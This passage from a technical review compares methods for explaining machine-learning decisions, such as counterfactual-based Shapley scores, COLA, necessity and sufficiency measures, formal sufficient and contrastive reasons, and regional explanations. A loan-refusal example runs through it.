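| Shapley score | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised frequency | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

The frequency score gives 1/5 of the credit to $x_5$, which the model doesn't use. Leaving $x_5$ unchanged would remove that error, but the other four features would then get 1/4 each, which still hides the special role of $x_1$.

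Albini and colleagues prove that the normalised frequency scores equal the CF-SHAP scores if two conditions hold. Every counterfactual in the set must be what they call maximally sparse, meaning that no smaller set of its changes would alter the decision, and CF-SHAP must use the model's decision (0 or 1) instead of its numerical output.

The proof starts from a counterfactual with $c$ changed features and restores their original values in random order. Restoring any one of them brings back the original result, so the first one restored gets all the credit. Each of the $c$ features is equally likely to come first, so each scores $1/c$. Features that the counterfactual left unchanged have no effect and score zero. These scores equal the normalised frequency scores for that counterfactual, and averaging over several counterfactuals preserves the equality.

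Both of the loan applicant's counterfactuals meet the condition. If the applicant earns £36,000 and owes £6,000, undoing the change in income lowers the output to 0.35, and undoing the change in debts lowers it to 0.40, both of which are refusals. The Shapley scores based on the decision are therefore 0.75 for income and 0.25 for debts, the same as the normalised frequencies.

The theorem also covers other rules that divide the whole payoff among the features and give interchangeable features equal shares. A weaker condition for agreement also exists, but it nearly restates the conclusion, since it amounts to requiring that the changed features have equal Shapley scores.

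Frequency scores therefore make sense as attributions only after someone has removed the needless changes, and Shapley values based on the decision then add nothing to a count. Shapley values based on the numerical output still add information, because they show that income contributed more than debts to the second loan counterfactual (0.185 against 0.135), whereas the count splits the credit equally.

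Agreement between the two methods doesn't determine which counterfactuals to use. In the six-feature example, three sets of changes alter the decision without including any unnecessary change: $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ with $x_3$, and $x_2$ with $x_4$. (The paper lists $x_1$ with $x_2$, and $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_4$, but those are the minimal sets of original values that preserve the decision.) A search that returns all three counterfactuals leads to scores of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the first four features. A search that returns only the counterfactual with the fewest changes gives all the credit to $x_1$, yet the two methods agree perfectly in both cases.

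Needless changes have a large effect in practice. Albini and colleagues (2023) computed the scores for 1,000 cases from HELOC, Lending Club and the Adult census data, again with the 100 nearest cases of the other class as counterfactuals. They then searched exhaustively for maximally sparse versions of those counterfactuals and computed the rank correlation between the feature rankings from the original and sparse versions. The correlation was between 0.03 and 0.77 for frequency scores and between 0.43 and 0.84 for SHAP-based scores. Normalising the frequency scores hardly changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

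A correlation of 0.03 means that the two rankings were almost unrelated, probably because real people seldom have exactly the same income or debts. When the counterfactuals are real people, nearly every numerical feature therefore counts as changed. Someone who wants frequency scores should avoid nearest neighbours, or at least prune them first.

### Scoring the changes within one counterfactual

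An applicant who receives a single counterfactual with four changes may want to know which of them matters most. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, offer two ways to score the changes. The first, CounterShapley, applies the Shapley formula to the changed features only, using the model's output after each combination of changes as that combination's value. For the counterfactual in which the applicant earns £36,000 and owes £6,000, income scores 0.185 and debts 0.135.

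Apart from the sign, these are the scores that CF-SHAP gave for the same counterfactual. SHAP also gives the same numbers as CounterShapley when its background holds only the counterfactual. Meulemeester and colleagues say that SHAP can't score counterfactuals because it measures everything from the average prediction, but that describes SHAP with its usual background. The practical advantage of their version is that a counterfactual with four changes needs only 16 queries, however many features the model has.

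The second method is greedy: at each step, it makes the remaining change that raises the output most and credits that feature with the rise. On the same counterfactual, income comes first and scores 0.20, and debts follow with 0.12. The greedy method needs fewer queries than CounterShapley when there are many changes, but each score depends on the changes made before it.

Greedy scores and CounterShapley values can give different impressions. In a loan example from the paper, to be approved the applicant would have to be 30 instead of 20, earn $2,200 instead of $1,500, live in California instead of New York, and be a woman instead of a man. The greedy method changes sex first, for a small gain. Changing salary later produces the largest rise, but only because sex and state have already changed. CounterShapley attributes 40.6% of the total rise to sex and 23.2% to salary. A bank that saw only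 the greedy scores could miss how heavily its model relies on sex.

Meulemeester and colleagues also plot the output for every combination of the changes. In this example, the plot shows that the other three changes alone, without the change in age, bring the applicant very close to the threshold. The plot reveals interactions that a single score per feature would hide, and would also show if a change was unnecessary. With many changes, however, it would have too many points to read.

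Scores computed from one counterfactual don't show whether the model uses the features that the counterfactual left unchanged. Meulemeester and colleagues trained a small decision tree that used three of five features. SHAP gave all three a nonzero score in every case, while CounterShapley gave them nonzero scores in only 44%, 20% and 44% of cases, respectively. LIME, by contrast, always gave some weight to the two unused features. A zero from CounterShapley means that this counterfactual didn't require changing the feature, so an auditor who concluded that the model ignores it would often be wrong.

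Another of their experiments shows that CounterShapley's scores depend on the direction of the nearest class boundary. They divided a square into four quadrants, assigned each diagonal pair to one class, and trained a random forest on it. When the quadrants were the same size, SHAP and LIME gave the horizontal feature about the same score everywhere. CounterShapley gave it a high score where the nearest boundary lay to the left or right, and a low one where it lay above or below. These scores suit an applicant looking for the smallest change that would produce a different result.

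### Using attributions to guide the search

Attributions can also help find counterfactuals. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) proposed LIME-C and SHAP-C for text and behavioural data, such as the words in a message or the web pages someone has visited. These methods rank the features by their LIME or SHAP scores, then remove them, starting with the highest, until the predicted class changes. The removed features form the counterfactual ("without these three words, the model would not have classified this message as spam").

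The approach replaces a search over all combinations with a single ranked list. It also guarantees validity, because it runs the model after each removal. But the ranking isn't updated as words are removed, so if removing one word makes another irrelevant, the method may still remove both. Meulemeester and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores didn't always change the decision.

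Loan data pose another problem, because income can't simply be removed. The method would have to replace it with a new value, and an attribution score doesn't supply one.

### Removing needless changes

COLA (Counterfactuals with Limited Actions) begins with complete counterfactuals and uses attributions to shorten them. You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed it to work with any model and any counterfactual method, for one person or a group. Finding the smallest set of changes exactly is too slow in general, so COLA approximates it:

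1. Generate counterfactuals $r_1,\dots,r_m$ for the people $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with any existing method.
2. Match people to counterfactuals so that the total distance is as small as possible. This means choosing weights $p_{ij}$ that minimise $\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\lVert x_i-r_j\rVert^2$, where $p_{ij}$ is the strength of the match between person $i$ and counterfactual $j$. (An optional extra term speeds up the calculation.)
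3. Compute each person's Shapley scores, with the matched counterfactuals as the background dataset.
4. Drop the signs and rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 over all people and features.
5. Choose a target value for each feature of each person, either from the best-matched counterfactual or from a weighted average.
6. Draw a fixed number of person–feature pairs at random, with the rescaled scores as probabilities. Change those features to their target values and leave everything else as it was.

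In the six-feature example, COLA would never change $x_5$, because its score is zero. If the user allowed only one change, COLA would pick $x_1$, which is enough by itself, in seven runs out of twelve, and a change that achieves nothing in the other five. Shapley scores therefore identify irrelevant changes reliably, but they show less reliably which of the relevant changes are enough.

You et al. tested COLA on four datasets with twelve models and five sources of counterfactuals, including DiCE, AReS and GLOBE-CE. They measured how much of the original counterfactuals' effect on the model's outputs remained after COLA reduced the number of changed features. The table gives the average number of changed features per person. The "before" column is calculated from the percentages they report.

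| Dataset | Features | Changed before COLA | Changed for 80% of the effect | Changed for the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 9 | about 7 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Hotel Bookings | 29 | about 17 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| COMPAS | 15 | about 8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| HELOC | 23 | about 17 | 2.4 | 7.7 |

COLA reached the full effect with 26–45% of the original changes. On the German Credit data, You and colleagues could also compute the best possible result for one measure of effect. COLA came close to it with counterfactuals from DiCE but fell further short with those from nearest neighbours.

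The same experiments provide better evidence for counterfactual backgrounds than the original test of CF-SHAP does. One variant of COLA used the same matching and target values but computed its Shapley scores against the training set. To get 80% of the effect, it needed 5.3 changes on German Credit and 8.6 on Hotel Bookings, compared with 1.7 and 2.5 for standard COLA. It never reached 80% on the other two datasets. Only the scores differed, so better directions can't explain the gap. The matching also matters, since a variant that paired people with counterfactuals at random needed 10.6 changes on Hotel Bookings.

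These figures describe groups, so they don't guarantee a result for each person. In an example from the paper, an online shop wants four visitors to register. One plan changes both the spending and the clicks of two visitors, while another changes only one figure for each of two visitors. Both plans lead to two registrations, half the full effect, so the plan with fewer changes counts as better. An 80% effect can likewise leave some people with their original result. COLA also doesn't query the model at the end to check each shortened counterfactual, so a bank would have to add that check before sending one to an applicant.

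A software version has removed a smaller share of the changes than the earlier experiments did. Zhu and You (2026), in *xai-cola*, ran it on German Credit and COMPAS with four sources of counterfactuals, and it removed between 8.2% and 45.3% of the changes. The largest cuts were to counterfactuals from DisCount, a method that moves a whole group at once. For DiCE, GLOBE-CE and the Wachter method, the library removed at most 24.9%. It scores each original feature as a whole, whereas the earlier experiments scored every category of a feature separately, which may account for some of the difference. Zhu and You do not report how many of the shortened counterfactuals still changed the decision.

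### How the source of the counterfactuals affects the result

CF-SHAP partly fixes context insensitivity because it bases its scores on a comparison that fits the person and the decision. Values from similar people are also better for filling in missing features. For example, a 29-year-old is less likely to be assigned thirty years in the same job if the values come from people of about the same age. But CF-SHAP still reports one number per feature, so it hides interactions between features as much as ordinary SHAP does.

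Computing attributions from counterfactuals does less to reduce disagreement, because it replaces the choice of background with a choice of counterfactuals. The applicant's debts score zero against one of the two counterfactuals and account for 42% of the gap against the other. With nearest neighbours, the scores depend on the distance measure and on how many neighbours the software uses. In the tests by Albini and colleagues (2022), the best number of neighbours ranged from 10 to 100 across datasets.

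Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, proposes a way to track such dependencies. The framework represents an explanation method as a chain of operations and attaches to each claim a record of its source, its assumptions, its limitations and the earlier claims it relies on. Zhong applies this to a recommender system that computes Shapley values, searches for a counterfactual among the highest-scoring features, and checks each candidate against the model. In CF-SHAP, the search comes before the attribution, so the record for the score given to the applicant's debts would have to include the counterfactuals and how the software found them. Sarpong and Commey include the background dataset in their checklist, but a reader would also need to know which method generated it. Zhong's paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether the records improve anyone's understanding.

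Attributions computed from a bad counterfactual will also be bad. In DiCE's example, a 22-year-old woman would have to become a married 65-year-old man. Attributions computed from that change would give age, sex and marital status a share of the credit if the model responded to them. An auditor might find this useful, but the woman couldn't act on it. If the counterfactual came from one of the accidental pockets that Laugel and colleagues found, the scores would describe the pocket. Nearest neighbours avoid this risk because they are real cases, although the nearest accepted customer may be far from an unusual applicant.

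COLA inherits errors differently, because it targets whatever outputs the original counterfactuals achieved. If an AReS rule fails for most of the people it covers, COLA can reproduce those failures with fewer changes and still score a full effect.

Removing changes can also make a counterfactual less realistic. Suppose the nearest accepted customer earns £39,000 and started a new job this year. If the model hardly responds to time in the job, COLA will probably keep the higher income and restore the applicant's two years with the same employer. The result is shorter, but it no longer describes a real customer, and it hides that the raise came with a change of job. Albini and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem on the Lending Club data, where explanations based on maximally sparse counterfactuals pointed to less plausible changes. This matters less to a developer who wants to know what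 the model responds to than to an applicant who has to act on the advice.

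## The view that explanations should state necessity and sufficiency

CF-SHAP and COLA combine attributions with counterfactuals, but neither comes with an explanation of what the two have in common. Mothilal and Tan argue that both describe causes of the model's output. On this view, a good explanation states which feature values were necessary for the output and which were sufficient. A counterfactual shows that a value was necessary, because changing it changes the output. An attribution comes closer to showing that a value was sufficient, meaning that the output stays the same as long as the value does.

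The loan applicant's income of £30,000 was both necessary and sufficient for the refusal. Raising it to £39,000 gets the loan, but if it stays at £30,000, even cutting the debts from £12,000 to £4,000 only brings the score to 0.40, and the loan is still refused. The debts were neither necessary nor sufficient, since the applicant is refused even with debts of £4,000, and could get the loan with debts of £12,000 if an income of £45,000 brought the score to 0.70. The SHAP scores of −0.45 for income and −0.15 for debts don't show this. An applicant who read them might start by paying off debts and still be refused.

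### Causes of a single output

Mothilal and Tan take their definitions from Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality, which concerns the causes of one particular event. They treat the trained model as the causal system, the features as possible causes and the output as the event. A set of feature values is an *actual cause* of the output if it meets three conditions.

1. The case has these values, and the model gives this output.
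2. There is some setting of the other features (not necessarily their real values) at which the output stays the same with these values in place but changes if they are replaced.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

A *but-for cause* meets the second condition with all other features left as they are. The applicant's income is a but-for cause of the refusal. The debts are only an actual cause. If the income were £36,000, debts of £12,000 would lead to a refusal (0.40) and debts of £6,000 would lead to a loan (0.52).

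Mothilal and Tan illustrate the definitions with a model of three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when

$$0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3\ \ge\ 0.5$$

Suppose all three features are 1, so the sum is 0.6. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and changes the output, so $x_1$ is a but-for cause. Setting $x_2$ to 0 leaves 0.5, which is still enough. $x_2$ becomes a but-for cause only if $x_3$ is 0, and the same holds for $x_3$ if $x_2$ is 0.

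No single feature is sufficient. With $x_1$ fixed at 1 and the others at 0, the sum is only 0.4, and without $x_1$ it never exceeds 0.2. Because strict conditions like these rarely hold for real models, Mothilal and Tan measure how often they hold:

$$\alpha=\Pr(x_j=a\text{ is a cause of }y^*\mid x_j=a,\ y=y^*),\qquad \beta=\Pr(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the degree of necessity and $\beta$ the degree of sufficiency. The arrow means that someone sets the feature to $a$ and lets the others vary. If all eight possible inputs are equally likely and only but-for causes count, the three features get these values:

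| Feature | Necessity ($\alpha$) | Sufficiency ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_2=1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_3=1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 1 guarantees the output, and so does fixing $x_1$ and $x_3$ at 1. This model therefore has two complete explanations, but anyone who examines one feature at a time will miss both.

### SHAP mixes the two

Mothilal and Tan say that LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency and counterfactual methods on necessity, which is only partly right for SHAP. Another of their example models outputs 1 when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge0.5$, where both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the input to explain has both equal to 1. The necessity and sufficiency figures below follow from the definitions, and the other rows are scores they report.

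| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the output changes if only this feature is redrawn | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency: the output stays if only this feature is kept | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, with the training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Share of DiCE's counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) proves that the quantity $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is the probability that the features in $S$ are sufficient for the output, so a Shapley score is an average gain in sufficiency. In this example, the probability of an output of 1 is 0.03 when neither feature is fixed. Fixing $x_1$ first raises it to 0.50, a gain of 0.47. Fixing $x_1$ after $x_2$ raises it from 0.11 to 1, a gain of 0.89. The average gain is 0.68, close to SHAP's 0.69.

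But 0.89 is also the necessity of $x_1$. The gain from fixing a feature last always equals the probability that the output would change if only that feature were redrawn. A SHAP score therefore blends necessity with sufficiency, and a reader can't separate the two. The counterfactual counts aren't a pure measure of necessity either, since they are almost equal for the two features.

### Do the top-ranked features matter most?

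Mothilal and Tan used counterfactuals to test the rankings that LIME and SHAP produce. They trained models on the Adult income, LendingClub and German Credit datasets, and took 200 test inputs from each. For every input, they used DiCE and the Wachter method to generate between one and eight counterfactuals under two restrictions.

- To measure necessity, they let only the feature ranked first, second or third change. The score is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the method found, counting only distinct ones that altered the prediction.
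- To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let all the others change. The score is the drop in the success rate compared with a search in which every feature could change.

On German Credit, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and their necessity was often below 30%. Altering the features outside the top three changed the model's prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was near zero on German Credit and Adult, because the search found counterfactuals just as easily with the top feature fixed.

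LendingClub was different because one feature, the grade the company gives each loan, dominates it. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. But the sufficiency of the top feature stayed below 20% when DiCE did the search.

The problem was more visible in a hospital model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. The model uses 222 features, 200 of which record whether the patient has a particular complaint. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse, which the model evidently relies on heavily. The counterfactuals also showed that changing demographic features could alter predictions. LIME ranked these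 features low on average, so an auditor who used LIME alone might have thought the model fair.

### Whether the test is fair to a ranking

Some of these results reflect the design of the test more than they reflect LIME or SHAP. On German Credit, the test compares changing one feature with changing up to 17. Mothilal and Tan also tried changing the top three features together, which raised necessity, though not to 100% when they asked for more than one counterfactual. That still compares three features with 17. A test of the ranking would compare the top three with other groups of three.

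Asking for several distinct counterfactuals also limits the necessity score of features with few possible values. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so it can supply at most one of eight counterfactuals, which caps its necessity at 12.5%. The loan grade has seven levels, so it can supply at most six of eight. This probably explains part of why its necessity fell rapidly as the number requested grew.

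The sufficiency test is stricter than the definition it is based on. $\beta$ is the share of situations in which the output stays the same, but a counterfactual search looks for a situation in which the output changes. In the model with three yes-or-no features, $x_1=1$ preserves the output three times out of four. A search with $x_1$ fixed would still find the one exception, and if asked for one counterfactual it would give $x_1$ a sufficiency of zero. A score near zero therefore shows that a feature doesn't guarantee the prediction, and few people would expect one feature among 20 to guarantee it.

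In the necessity test, higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. The only exception outside the hospital data was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult, which was usually education. But the test does undermine a common way of reading a ranking. Someone told that savings were "the main reason" for a refusal will probably assume that more savings would have helped, and on German Credit that assumption would often be wrong.

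### Sets of features instead of single ones

Watson and colleagues avoid the problem with single features by scoring sets of features. Their method, LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency), lists the smallest sufficient sets of feature values, then measures how much of the model's behaviour they cover.

1. Generate inputs by keeping some of the case's values and filling in the rest from reference cases, such as customers whom the model accepted.
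2. For each set of values $c$, estimate the probability of sufficiency, $P(f(z)=y\mid c\text{ holds in }z)$. This is the share of inputs with these values that get the output $y$.
3. Go through the sets from small to large. Keep each one whose sufficiency reaches a threshold $\tau$, and skip any set that contains one already on the list.
4. Compute the cumulative necessity of the list, $P(\text{at least one listed set holds in }z\mid f(z)=y)$.

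For the earlier model with three yes-or-no features, equally likely inputs and a threshold of 0.9, LENS would list "$x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$" and "$x_1=1$ and $x_3=1$". Their cumulative necessity is 1 because every input with an output of 1 contains at least one of the pairs. Either pair alone would cover two thirds of those inputs. With a threshold of 0.7, LENS would list only "$x_1=1$", which is shorter but wrong a quarter of the time.

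Necessity here means coverage, not the effect of changing a feature. A low figure means that the model often reaches the same result in ways the list leaves out, which an attribution does not show.

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors, a later method by LIME's developers that searches for a single sufficient rule. On 100 inputs from German Credit, the sets from LENS always reached the threshold of 0.9, while the rules from Anchors missed it 14% of the time. They also compared LENS with SHAP on 50 inputs from the same data, using sets of one to nine features. At every size, the best set from LENS preserved the prediction more often than SHAP's top features did. Using equal numbers of features makes this comparison fairer than comparing one feature with 17, but LENS selects its sets by the same measure used to score them.

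LENS checks every possible set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Watson and colleagues reply that people can't use long explanations anyway, and suggest grouping raw features into meaningful parts. They did this for a spam filter by dividing each email into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. That makes sense for emails, but grouping a loan applicant's income and debts under "finances" would hide what the applicant most needs to know.

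### When features affect each other

Mothilal and Tan both make the common assumption that features change independently. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives an example where they don't. A bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings consist of an initial deposit plus 30% of income, so a change in income also changes savings.

An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. The income and deposit are sufficient as long as nobody interferes with the savings, which Beckers calls weak sufficiency. If the bank tells the applicant that these two facts are enough, and the applicant then spends 20,000 of the savings, the bank refuses the loan. Savings of 45,001, by contrast, are enough whatever the applicant earns, which Beckers calls direct sufficiency. The two notions coincide if features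 are independent, so a method that assumes independence can't reveal the difference. Beckers suggests that an explanation should also name the variables that must be left alone.

LEWIS, developed by Galhotra and colleagues in 2021, builds such dependencies into the scores. It uses two probabilities defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

$$\text{nec}=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),\qquad \text{suf}=P(y_x\mid x',y')$$

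Let $x$ be a high income, $x'$ a low one, $y$ a loan and $y'$ a refusal. Necessity is the probability that a customer who had a high income and got the loan would have been refused with a low income. Sufficiency is the probability that a refused customer with a low income would have got the loan with a high income. Both probabilities include the effects of income on other features. An income of £37,000 is sufficient in this sense if the applicant puts half of the raise towards debts, but not if the debts stay the same.

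LEWIS needs a causal model to calculate these effects. According to Watson and colleagues, it can compute exact probabilities if the model's structure allows, and otherwise gives upper and lower bounds.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) included LEWIS in a comparison in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*. On a dataset about serious loan delinquency, it scored 0.999 for necessity but 0.347 for sufficiency. Chen and colleagues first had to convert the features LEWIS selected into ranges of values, which may partly explain the low sufficiency score.

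### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Researchers in formal logic drop the probabilities and ask what the model guarantees. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the standard definitions. For a case $x$, a set of features $S$ is a *sufficient reason* if

$$f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every }z$$

so that keeping the features in $S$ preserves the prediction whatever values the others take. It is a *contrastive reason* if

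$$f(z_S;\,x_{\bar S})\ne f(x)\quad\text{for some }z$$

so that some change to the features in $S$ alone alters the prediction. The features that a counterfactual changes form a contrastive reason.

The two kinds determine each other. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020, as *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) recounts, that the minimal reasons of each kind are the minimal "hitting sets" of the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a list. The model with three yes-or-no features shows how this works when all three are 1:

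| Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|
| $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_1,x_3\}$ | $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$ |

A sufficient reason combines $x_1$ from the first contrastive set with either feature from the second. A contrastive reason combines a feature from each sufficient reason, which gives either $x_1$ alone, since it is in both, or $x_2$ and $x_3$ together.

The proof is by contradiction. If a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive reason, changing the features in the contrastive reason could alter the prediction even though all the values in the sufficient reason, which supposedly guarantee that prediction, stayed the same.

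One LENS example has the same pattern. A film-review classifier wrongly rated "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve the rating, and replacing any one of the three with "plate" reversed it.

This result goes further than Mothilal and Tan's claim that attributions and counterfactuals complement each other. Complete lists of the two kinds of reason contain the same information in different forms, while SHAP scores contain less. SHAP scores can't distinguish a model that outputs the product of two yes-or-no features from one that outputs the larger, but the reasons can. When both features are 1, the product stays at 1 only if both features do, while the larger value stays at 1 if either does. Lists of reasons therefore address context insensitivity directly, at least for predicted classes.

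The lists have to be complete, though. If a search found only the contrastive reason $\{x_1\}$, its hitting set would also be $\{x_1\}$, which isn't sufficient. The few counterfactuals that DiCE returns for one applicant therefore can't be safely converted into sufficient reasons.

A set that is good by one standard can also be poor by the other, because important features may lie outside it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proposes to search for a set that does well on both, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (not the $\alpha$ above):

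$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S)+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S)$$

$\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ is the change in the output when only the features in $S$ are kept. $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ is the remaining distance from the model's average output when the features in $S$ are removed. The user must choose the weight and the maximum size $k$, so two users can still get different explanations of the same prediction.

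### Existence, number and cost

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when such explanations exist and how hard they are to find. Amgoud and Cooper look only at statements about how a result could change. They use "sufficient reason" to mean new values that would alter the decision, which differs from how Bassan and colleagues use the term.

Their example is a model that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On hot days it suggests the beach. It suggests the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema. Their five types of counterfactual make the following kinds of statement:

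| Kind of statement | Example | Always available? |
|---|---|---|
| Without these values, the model never gives this result | Unless it is hot, never the beach | no |
| Replacing these values in this case alters the result, whatever the replacement | Mild day, climber: any other temperature rules out the mountains | no |
| With these values, the model never gives this result | On a hot day, never the cinema | yes |
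| The same, using only values that this case lacks | Freezing day, reader: heat rules out the cinema | no |
| Replacing these values in this case with these particular ones alters the result | Freezing day, reader: a taste for skiing would change the cinema to the mountains | yes |

Nearly all counterfactual methods produce the last kind, which gives the weakest guarantee. For example, liking skiing changes the model's suggestion on a freezing day, but on a mild day the model would still suggest the cinema.

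Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an explanation that names only the case's own values and guarantees a different result whatever replaces them. No such explanation exists for a reader on a freezing day. Loan data would often have the same problem. The applicant's income isn't such an explanation, because the model would also refuse an income of £31,000.

The number of explanations also varies widely. For a hot day and a friend who likes climbing, there is one statement of the first kind in the table and eight of the third. Six of the eight just describe a complete situation in which the model suggests something else. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that people would prefer statements about which existing values matter, because these are shorter and fewer. They base this on earlier cognitive science research and did not test it themselves.

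Finding most of these explanations is NP-hard, even if the model is a known logical formula with yes-or-no features, so no algorithm can find them in polynomial time for every model unless P equals NP.

Bassan and colleagues found that explaining one prediction can be much harder computationally than explaining many. They relax the definition of a sufficient reason so that it must preserve the prediction only with probability at least $\delta$. For one prediction by a neural network or a tree ensemble, finding a set from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard. An earlier result shows that this can be hard even for a decision tree. Over a fixed dataset, however, finding a set that meets the threshold on average takes polynomial time.

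Keeping an extra feature can make the explanation of a single case worse. Suppose a model outputs 0 only when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and the case to explain is $(1,1)$, with an output of 1. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, keeping nothing preserves the output with a probability of 0.75, while keeping $x_1$ lowers this to 0.5. Averaged over all four inputs, the probability is 0.625 with nothing kept, 0.75 with either feature and 1 with both. Because this average never falls when a feature is added, a simple procedure can start with all the features, repeatedly remove the one whose removal lowers the average least, and stop when any further removal would take the average below $\delta$.

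This result is of limited use to a bank because a global sufficient reason is only a list of features. It can show that income and debts determine 90% of decisions, but not which incomes and debts lead to a loan. The number of such lists can also be huge, growing almost as fast as the number of possible feature sets, and the procedure returns just one. Requiring $\delta=1$ leaves a single list, but it contains every feature that ever affects a decision, which may be all of them.

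The hardness results describe the worst case, so they don't rule out explaining a particular loan decision. With a dozen features, a computer can check every set of features. But the results mean that a method for large models must usually give up either the guarantee or the smallest explanation.

### From one case to a region

SNRE (Sufficient and Necessary Regional Explanations), which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, is the closest that this approach has come to a summary of a model. It looks for a region $A$ of inputs and a range $B$ of outputs such that inputs inside $A$ lead to $B$ and inputs outside $A$ don't. The measure is

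$$\text{PNS}(A,B)=P\bigl(f(x)\in B\mid x\in A\bigr)\times P\bigl(f(x)\notin B\mid x\notin A\bigr)$$

The first factor is the region's sufficiency and the second is its necessity. A T-CREx rule describes a region where the model usually gives the wanted result, but the model may also often give that result elsewhere. SNRE penalises a region that leaves out those other cases.

It works in three steps.

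1. Describe the boundary of $A$ with one quadratic equation, which can include every feature, its square and the products of pairs.
2. Give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much it contributes to the equation.
3. Replace the sharp edges of $A$ and $B$ with gradual ones, so that gradient descent can adjust the equation, the weights and the output range together. Afterwards, drop the features with weights of 0.5 or less.

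Chen and colleagues compared it with 17 other methods on test data from four tabular datasets. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | SNRE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| Give Me Some Credit (delinquency) | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Phishing Websites | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| German Credit | 0.750 | 0.720 |

On German Credit, about 88% of the cases inside the region had an output in the target range, and about 86% of those outside it did not. The lead over the next-best method was small compared with the variation between runs. LENS scored between 0.250 and 0.507, but Chen and colleagues had converted its output into ranges of values, as they did for LEWIS. LENS is meant to explain individual predictions, and these scores are weak evidence of how well it does that.

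Necessity is also easy to achieve when the target output is rare. Every method scored at least 0.978 for necessity on the delinquency data, probably because the model seldom predicts delinquency, so almost any region would have few such predictions outside it.

Unlike a single counterfactual, SNRE provides a general statement about many inputs, and it scores that statement for both errors and omissions. But if $B$ means "accepted", the perfect region is the model's whole acceptance region, so SNRE amounts to a surrogate with a quadratic boundary. Chen and colleagues say they don't aim to recover the full region. A model that accepts several unrelated groups of customers would need several equations.

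The equation is also hard to read. It has 21 coefficients with five features and 231 with 20. The version for the phishing data had 9,452 trainable parameters before SNRE dropped any features. Chen and colleagues tried simpler shapes, including boxes that would read as ordinary rules, but these scored lower. They call the quadratic form interpretable because one can work out its centre and axes, but they didn't test whether people understand it.

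SNRE also requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, which rules out XGBoost and random forests, two of the most common choices for loan data. If a bank uses a neural network, the region could help an auditor see which features separate confident approvals from other results. A refused applicant would still need a counterfactual that has been checked against the model.

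## The view that post-hoc explanation cannot be made reliable

Some critics think that no improvement in method will make post-hoc explanations reliable enough for decisions such as loan approvals. They argue that a bank can often use a readable model instead, which leaves nothing opaque to explain. Their case also rests on mathematical proofs that common explanations can't support the conclusions people draw from them.

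### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that anyone making high-stakes decisions, for example in healthcare or criminal justice, should use models that people can read. The argument is that a completely faithful explanation of an opaque model would reproduce its whole computation, so nobody would need the original model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and someone refused a loan can't tell whether theirs is one of them. A readable model is its own explanation. For example, a bank that added points for income and subtracted points for debts could print the whole calculation in the refusal letter.

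This objection applies more to surrogates such as LIME's equation than to counterfactuals. If the bank's model accepts the application with an income of £39,000, then the statement that the applicant would have got the loan with that income is true. But a statement about one changed application describes very little of the model, and Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much.

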